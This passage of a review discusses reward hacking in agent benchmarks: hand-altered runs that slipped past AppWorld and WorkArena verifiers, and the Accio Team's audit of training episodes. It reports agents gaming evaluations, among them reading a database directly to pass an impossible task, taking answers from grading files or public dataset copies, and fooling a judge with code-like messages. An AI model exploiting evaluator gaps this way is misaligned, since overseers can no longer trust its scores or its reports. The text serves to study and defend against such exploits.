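Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, tested the verifiers of AppWorld (simulated everyday apps) and WorkArena (browser tasks in business software) on altered runs. Some of these runs left out part of the work or entered a wrong value. Others completed the task correctly and then made an unrequested change. A separate check of the stored data confirmed what each run had done.

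The evaluators rejected 252 of the 261 runs with missing or wrong work, and the other nine were harmless because the omitted field already had the right value. But they missed some extra changes. In one AppWorld task, an agent has to send payment requests to three coworkers who haven't paid for a dinner. A run that sent one of the requests twice still passed, because the evaluator matched requests to people without counting them. With a count added, the evaluators for this task and a similar one about a song queue caught all six duplicates and still accepted all six correct runs.

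In WorkArena, all 36 runs that filled in an unrequested field passed when the evaluator checked them once, after submission. A script on the page is supposed to record such changes, but submitting the form loads a new page and erases what it recorded. Checking after every step caught some of these changes, but missed a text field or a link to another record if the agent filled it in last.

An agent trained on the payment task would get full reward whether or not it sent the duplicate. Training would therefore neither encourage nor discourage duplicates, and an agent that retries after a slow response could keep doing so.

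Abrich wrote the alterations by hand after reading the evaluators' code, so the results don't show how often real agents make these mistakes. Froger and colleagues ran similar tests on Gaia2's evaluator and note that such tests "only catch anticipated behaviors". Nobody had anticipated the code-like messages that fooled the evaluator's judge, so the tests missed them.

Another of Abrich's tests, which requires less imagination, scores a correct run for one task as an attempt at another. None of these runs passed in AppWorld or WorkArena. WebShop would suit this test well because it scores purchases automatically. In a store with 1,000 products, scoring every product against 500 instructions would take at least 500,000 calculations, and more where products have options. People could then review the products that earned full marks without being the target, which would include the cabinet lights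 if the store stocked them.

### Reviewing whole episodes before training

Some exploits appear only in the agent's intermediate steps, so the Accio Team reviews complete episodes in three stages. Programs first search for warning signs, such as an unusually high reward for very little work. Reviewers then read each episode in the context of its task, and every suspicious case gets a second, independent review. Finally, the team checks the most serious cases against the raw record of tool calls and confirms a hack only if a specific action caused the evaluation to go wrong.

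In its latest audit of 4,352 episodes, the team confirmed four hacks, all from repeated attempts at one task. A random sample of 200 episodes would have had about an 83% chance of missing all four, so the automatic search in the first stage matters. The team concludes that the hacks came mainly from faulty tasks and evaluators rather than deliberate deception by the model.

Reviews matter especially when developers choose training tasks by how agents score on them. A common rule keeps tasks that an agent sometimes passes and drops those it always fails. The Accio Team describes an impossible task that required a broken tool. An agent could still occasionally pass it by reading the underlying database directly, so the rule would keep the task as a useful challenge and training would reinforce the exploit. Other agents found answers in grading files that were available too early, or in public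 copies of the dataset. The team now adds the grading files only after the agent has finished, and applies the same restrictions and reviews when selecting tasks as during training.

The audit's strict definition of a hack makes false positives rare, but it excludes ordinary errors. If an agent bought the cabinet lights because it misread the title, the audit would not count the purchase as a hack, since the agent manipulated nothing. Unless someone corrected the score, the episode would still be used in training as a perfect purchase.
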